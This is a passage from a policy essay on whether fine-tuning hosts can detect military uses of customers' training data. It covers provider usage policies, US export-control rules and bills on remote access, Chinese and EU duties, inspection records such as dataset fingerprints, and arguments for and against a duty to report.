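The sixth premise of the argument for watching hosted services is that findings reach someone who can act on them. To act, that person usually has to show that a customer broke a particular rule. Rules against military adaptation mostly depend on how the customer intends to use the tuned model, and customers with very different intentions can upload the same training file.

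### Three datasets and their possible uses

If a customer uploads 20,000 aerial photographs with every vehicle and building labelled, and trains a model to reproduce the labels, the provider can see exactly what the model is learning to recognise. A relief agency could use the model to find passable roads after a flood, and an artillery unit could use it to find targets. Whether the use is military depends on who receives the model's output and what they do with it. The customer's name is limited evidence of the use, because armies also carry out flood relief.

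More specific labels would tell the provider something. Bayes' rule gives the amount:

odds after reading the file = odds before × P(file | prohibited use) / P(file | permitted use)

In an invented example, one in 100 customers with aerial photographs has a prohibited use, so the odds start at 1 to 99. Labels such as "truck" are about equally common in prohibited and permitted projects, so their likelihood ratio is about 1 and reading them barely changes the odds. If labels for missile launchers appear in 40 percent of prohibited projects and 0.5 percent of permitted ones, such as the work of arms-control researchers, the likelihood ratio is 80. Finding those labels raises the probability of a prohibited use to about 45 percent, which is enough to justify questioning the customer but not accusing them.

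A second customer has records of stock levels, distances and deadlines, and uses reinforcement fine-tuning to teach a model to write delivery plans. The grader rewards goods that arrive on time and subtracts points for fuel. A supermarket chain, a hospital group and an army brigade would all want such a model. The records might mention ammunition, but the customer could replace product names with numbers with little harm to the training. A grader that also subtracted points for trucks lost to enemy fire would reveal the military purpose, but the customer can keep the grader on its own computer. The best further evidence is the contract that names who is paying for the plans. Even with that contract, an inspector would need a rule on whether delivering food to soldiers counts as military use.

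The third dataset contains questions and answers about organophosphorus compounds, a family that includes both pesticides and nerve agents. The answers cover toxicity, how the compounds break down and how to treat exposure. A pesticide maker, a poison centre or a weapons programme could use this dataset. If the objective favours the most toxic compounds, a weapons programme becomes more likely, but a pesticide maker also looks for compounds that are toxic to pests.

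Detailed instructions for making a nerve agent would break most providers' rules no matter who uploaded them. For less extreme material, the law depends on purpose. The Chemical Weapons Convention treats a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and quantity that fit that purpose. The deciding facts therefore concern the customer's laboratory, permits and purchases, and a fine-tuning host has no records of these.

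Automatic screening does not fill this gap, because it sorts data by type of harm rather than by use. The photographs and delivery records would probably pass no matter who uploaded them, and the poison centre's file might be the only one flagged.

### What providers forbid

Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) bans using its models to help create cyberweapons or nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological weapons that could cause mass casualties. It has no clause on military customers as such. A broader clause bans helping to plan activities that "present a risk of death or bodily harm to individuals". The artillery unit's model would seem to breach that clause and planning the brigade's food deliveries would not, while planning ammunition deliveries could be argued either way.

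That policy appears to be written for the company's own models. The general service terms still bind a customer who tunes Qwen on Tinker. They contain no list of weapons, but they ban unlawful uses and any use that Thinking Machines Lab considers harmful or objectionable "in our sole discretion". The company can therefore refuse a suspicious job without proving what it was for.

Other providers set different limits. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 banned using its services to develop, buy or use weapons, including conventional ones, and required the company's approval for national security work. In 2025, AWS's responsible AI policy banned, among weapons uses, only the use of AI to perform a lethal function without human authorisation or control. If an officer approved every decision a targeting model made, the model could comply with AWS's rule but still break OpenAI's.

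The rules on Bedrock also depend on the model. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* includes Anthropic's terms for Claude, which require customers to answer reasonable requests to verify their identity and use of the service. The additional terms for Qwen3-32B are the model's own licence, a standard open-source licence with no restrictions on use.

A right to question customers is useful because their answers may supply facts that the dataset lacks. Customers can lie, but a false statement is often easier to prove than an intention. Thinking Machines already requires Tinker customers to confirm that they are not on a US restricted-party list, that no listed party owns half or more of them, and that they are not using the service for an end use prohibited by trade law. If the company discovers a breach, it can suspend the account immediately. Disputes go to confidential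 arbitration, so a regulator might never hear about them.

### American rules on customers, chips and training

As of early December 2026, no American rule in force appears to require hosts to read their customers' training data. Existing and proposed measures mostly concern who the customers are and how much computing power they get.

| Measure | Main requirement | Status in early December 2026 |
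|---|---|---|
| Customer-identification proposal, January 2024 | Cloud companies verify foreign customers and report some of their training runs | Apparently never made final |
| Export-control guidance, May 2025 | A licence may be necessary for training that serves certain weapons or military-intelligence uses | Published; interprets existing rules |
| Chip-export rule, January 2026 | Buyers of licensed chips in China screen remote users | Final rule |
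| Interim rule on remote access, November 2026 | Suppliers need a licence for chips in data centres that serve large Chinese customers | In force since 19 November |
| Remote Access Security Act | The government may control remote access to items such as chips | Passed the House in January; awaiting a Senate vote at the end of July |
| Cloud Security Act | Cloud companies may report suspected misuse voluntarily | Introduced in June |

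The 2024 proposal came closest to a general reporting duty. It applied to American sellers of infrastructure as a service (rented processors, storage and networks) and their foreign resellers, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They would have had to report any transaction they knew could let a foreign person train a large AI model useful for malicious hacking, according to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, took comments until 29 April 2024. One of the two executive orders behind the proposal, 14110, has since been revoked. The reporting duty probably would not have covered a small model tuned on army manuals anyway, because it was neither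 large nor useful for hacking.

The May 2025 guidance is more relevant to fine-tuning. In a policy statement, BIS (2025) warned that a licence may be needed when someone knows that a model trained for a company based in China or another country under an American arms embargo will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Two of the statement's three clauses cover exporting chips or putting them to a new use. The third covers any "support" or service that an American provides, so it could apply to a host that trains only in the United States and never ships a chip.

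The guidance still leaves out much military adaptation. An army's reconnaissance branch is a military-intelligence user, but the brigade that wants delivery plans may not be. BIS also describes training as feeding "large quantities of data" into a model, and a customer's lawyer could argue that a few thousand examples don't qualify.

BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), published the same day, recommends that chip suppliers find out where a customer's ultimate parent company is based, ask for a signed statement of end use, and get cloud operators to confirm that they are not providing access for training on behalf of companies in the embargoed countries. Under the guidance, a refusal to confirm is a possible warning sign. None of the recommended checks involves looking at training data.

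BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) similarly requires buyers of licensed chips in China to use "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

The November rule changed BIS's position, which it had given companies in 2009 and again in 2014, that providing cloud computing capacity was not an export (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). In announcing the rule, BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop customers from getting around chip controls through data centres in third countries. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the embargoed countries (Morrison Foerster,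 *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Operators that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies (Stan, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, 2026).

A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its total processing performance is 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800. The threshold is therefore equivalent to about 760 H100s. A data centre that ran 700 H100s around the clock for Chinese companies would stay below it and could supply 16,800 GPU-hours a day, enough for about 100 projects the size of *SALUTE*.

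To comply, an operator needs to know where its customers are based and how much computing they use. A company that rents out GPUs already has most of this information. Reading the training data would not help either kind of company stay within the threshold.

### Bills that could include fine-tuning hosts

Supporters of the Remote Access Security Act want to give BIS firmer authority than it has under current law. When its sponsors introduced the Senate version, the Office of Senator McCormick (2025) quoted the argument that BIS "has no authority to require a license" for training on American chips through the cloud. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) reported on 30 July that the bill was awaiting a Senate vote and might pass as part of the annual defence bill. BIS would still have to write the controls, because the bill itself restricts nobody.

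The Senate and House versions of the bill treat hosted fine-tuning differently. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), explains that the Senate version covers only infrastructure as a service. It would cover a customer who rented bare GPUs, but that customer could avoid it by training on a managed platform. The Senate version would therefore leave out managed platforms, which see more of a training run than the infrastructure providers it covers. IAPS proposes adding services that let customers "develop, train, fine-tune, or operate" an AI model. The House version is much broader and appears to include access to finished software, which could give BIS power over the use of AI models as well as chips.

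The Commerce Department, which oversees BIS, has already tried to restrict access to particular models. According to IAPS, the Secretary of Commerce told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a licence to export two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreign nationals anywhere. The letter relied on existing rules about military intelligence. Anthropic shut off access, but IAPS considers it unclear whether those rules cover someone who uses a model remotely and never receives its weights.

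IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) reports that the Cloud Security Act would let cloud companies tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse but would not require them to.

### Chinese and European duties

China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI explicitly cover fine-tuning data. A company that offers a generative AI service to the public must use lawfully obtained data and improve its quality, in both pre-training and "optimisation training". This duty falls on the company that offers the finished service, so it is unclear whether a host that tunes a model for someone else's product must check the data. The measures apply only to models offered to the public.

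The European Union's AI Act similarly places its training-data duties on the developers of models and high-risk systems. It excludes systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes. The EU's Digital Services Act rules out any general obligation for hosting services to monitor what they store, but a host that becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life must tell the authorities. Whether a fine-tuning service counts as a hosting service under that act is open to argument. If it does, reading a file could give the provider a duty to report that it would not otherwise have.

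### A legal reason not to look

American export law also gives hosts a reason not to read customers' files. Suppose a company in Beijing uploads photographs of missile launchers, and one line of the file mentions a reconnaissance unit. If an employee of the host reads that line, the host knows the likely end use, and finishing the job without a licence could lead to civil or criminal penalties. Prosecutors have a weaker case if nobody opens the file.

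Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* quotes the legal definition of knowledge as including "awareness of a high probability". Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* argues that the May 2025 guidance put cloud companies on notice about Chinese customers, so BIS may in some cases treat them as having known of a violation. BIS also forbids exporters to "self-blind", or deliberately avoid facts that would trigger a licence requirement.

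The ban on self-blinding is easier to apply to a shipping address than to a training file. A host has good reasons to keep hospitals' and manufacturers' data confidential, and it can cite the same promise of confidentiality when a military customer appears. Ignoring a software alert about the Beijing company's file would look like deliberate avoidance, but never building software that could recognise missile launchers probably would not. The safest course for a host may therefore be to screen for hate and violence but not military subjects, and to keep few records.

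A safe harbour could reduce this incentive by protecting a host from penalties for training it had already carried out in good faith, provided it screened its jobs and promptly reported any suspicious ones. Without such protection, a host that screens carefully takes on more legal risk than one that does not screen.

### Records for an international inspector

Suppose two governments agree not to convert general-purpose models to military use, and each lets inspectors visit its fine-tuning hosts. The inspectors could ask for several kinds of record.

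| Record | What it could establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Customer and payment details | Who opened the account | Whether the customer was acting for someone else |
| Job log | The time, base model, settings and number of tokens | The subject and purpose |
| Dataset fingerprint | That a file shown later is the one used in training | What the model was for |
| Advantages or token weights | Which answers the training favoured | Why the customer favoured them |
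| Saved weights | How the tuned model behaves | How anyone used it elsewhere |
| Download log | When the weights left the service | Where they went |

A dataset fingerprint, or cryptographic hash, is a short number that software calculates from a file. Changing one letter of the file produces a different number. The host would send inspectors the fingerprint when a job started. If the inspectors asked to see the file a year later, they could recalculate the number and know whether the customer had altered anything. Until then, they would learn almost nothing about the contents. Fingerprints are useless for finding forbidden datasets, because a customer could change the fingerprint by adding a space to the file.

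Fingerprints could also limit how much of a file the inspectors see. If each line had its own fingerprint, inspectors could choose 100 lines at random and ask the customer to reveal only those. The software would have to add a secret random number to each line before fingerprinting it. Otherwise an inspector could guess a short line, calculate its fingerprint and check for a match. On Tinker, where there is no file, the host would need to fingerprint every batch together with its advantages.

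A matching fingerprint does not prove that the dataset produced the tuned model. To check whether it did, inspectors could repeat the training from the same base model, with the same batches in the same order, and compare the resulting weights, allowing for small differences between GPUs. They would not need access to a private grader, because the recorded replies and advantages are all the server used the first time.

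Repeating a run is impractical for the largest models but affordable for most fine-tuning. The library's job, for example, cost $13.20. For longer jobs, the host could save the weights at regular intervals, and inspectors could repeat only a sample of the stretches between saves. If a run had 50 stretches and the customer had swapped the data in five, repeating ten at random would catch at least one of them about 69 percent of the time.

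All this depends on records that hosts may not keep. Thinking Machines Lab agrees to return or destroy a customer's confidential information on written request, apart from ordinary backups, and to certify the destruction. Anthropic's terms on Bedrock contain a similar promise but exempt what the law requires it to keep. An agreement would therefore need national laws that set a minimum retention period for adapters and advantages as well as files.

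### Keeping secrets during an inspection

Neither government would let the other's inspectors browse its companies' data. Both sides could instead agree on inspection software, run it on the host's machines and release only the result. Confidential computing could help, because attestation would show both sides that only the agreed software had run. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a precedent in "managed access", which lets the inspected side cover sensitive equipment and papers while inspectors check a specific point.

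The software would still have to identify military data using only what the file showed about the customer's purpose. Its tests might also reveal secrets. If a test recognised the design of a particular missile, the other side would learn what the test's developers knew about that missile, so governments would probably leave out their most useful tests.

Inspections would not cover classified work. AWS and Microsoft run separate clouds for secret and top-secret US government data, and the US government would not let a foreign inspector read files there. It might agree to declare the sites and let inspectors count the machines. A ministry that wanted to fine-tune a model for targeting would naturally use one of these clouds or its own hardware.

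### Proving that nothing else happened

With good records, inspectors could establish that a declared run used a particular dataset and produced a particular set of weights. They could then argue about whether the dataset was military. But no amount of evidence about declared runs would show that nobody carried out an undeclared one.

Inspectors could try to account for every GPU-hour at a single host. A site with 1,000 GPUs has 720,000 GPU-hours in a 30-day month, and the declared training jobs, ordinary use of finished models and idle time should add up to that total. But a 1 percent measurement error would leave 7,200 GPU-hours unexplained, enough for 43 runs the size of *SALUTE*. The host could also record a fine-tuning job as ordinary use, and inspectors would need something like power measurements to detect this.

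Inspectors would have records only from the hosts they inspected. Scher and Thiergart's scheme for large training runs can ignore small sites, but an agreement on fine-tuning could not. It would have to cover university clusters, rented machines and gaming computers in both countries, along with any capacity that either side used abroad. Inspecting hosts could support a claim that, say, 5,000 particular jobs complied, but not that a country has no military conversions.

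### For and against a duty to report

The strongest argument for reporting duties is that hosts now have an incentive not to inspect training data. If one host screens for military data while its competitors do not, it takes on legal risk and loses customers. A reporting duty on all hosts would remove much of that disadvantage. Today a host can close a suspicious account and tell nobody, and the customer can then upload the same file to another host that knows nothing about the first attempt. A government that received reports from both hosts could notice the pattern.

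Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (2026) makes a related case for closing the cloud "loophole" in export controls. But that case concerns access to advanced chips, and it is stronger for large training runs than for fine-tuning, which a military can do on a few GPUs of its own. Mandatory reports would mostly concern careless customers, customers of closed models, and people who did not know a rule applied to them. Those reports could still be useful, but a lack of them should not reassure a government about foreign armies.

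Opponents argue that such rules would harm legitimate companies and their customers. In a letter on the 2024 proposal, SIIA (2024), a software industry association, and several other trade groups argued that identifying customers would do little to stop malicious hackers and could, by raising privacy concerns, reduce foreign trust in American cloud companies. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) warns that the bill could disrupt compliance systems that companies built on nearly twenty years of official advice that cloud computing is not an export. The privacy objection is stronger for fine-tuning because a report could expose a hospital's letters or a manufacturer's experiments. If hosts had to report every job that an automatic auditor flagged, most reports would also be false alarms. Foreign customers might choose hosts that American law does not reach, which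 would leave the US government unable to see their jobs.

These are good objections to a broad duty. A narrower duty could require hosts to keep fingerprints and job logs for a fixed period, and to report a job only after a person had reviewed it and both the data and the customer's identity pointed to a prohibited use. In the invented example of the aerial photographs, labels for missile launchers raised the probability of a prohibited use to 45 percent. If the customer's ownership records also showed a pattern 50 times as common among prohibited users as among permitted ones, and independent of the labels, the probability would reach about 98 percent. The trade groups did not oppose every obligation. They preferred programmes aimed at deterring abuse, and they asked the Commerce Department to consider reporting on AI training separately from customer identification.
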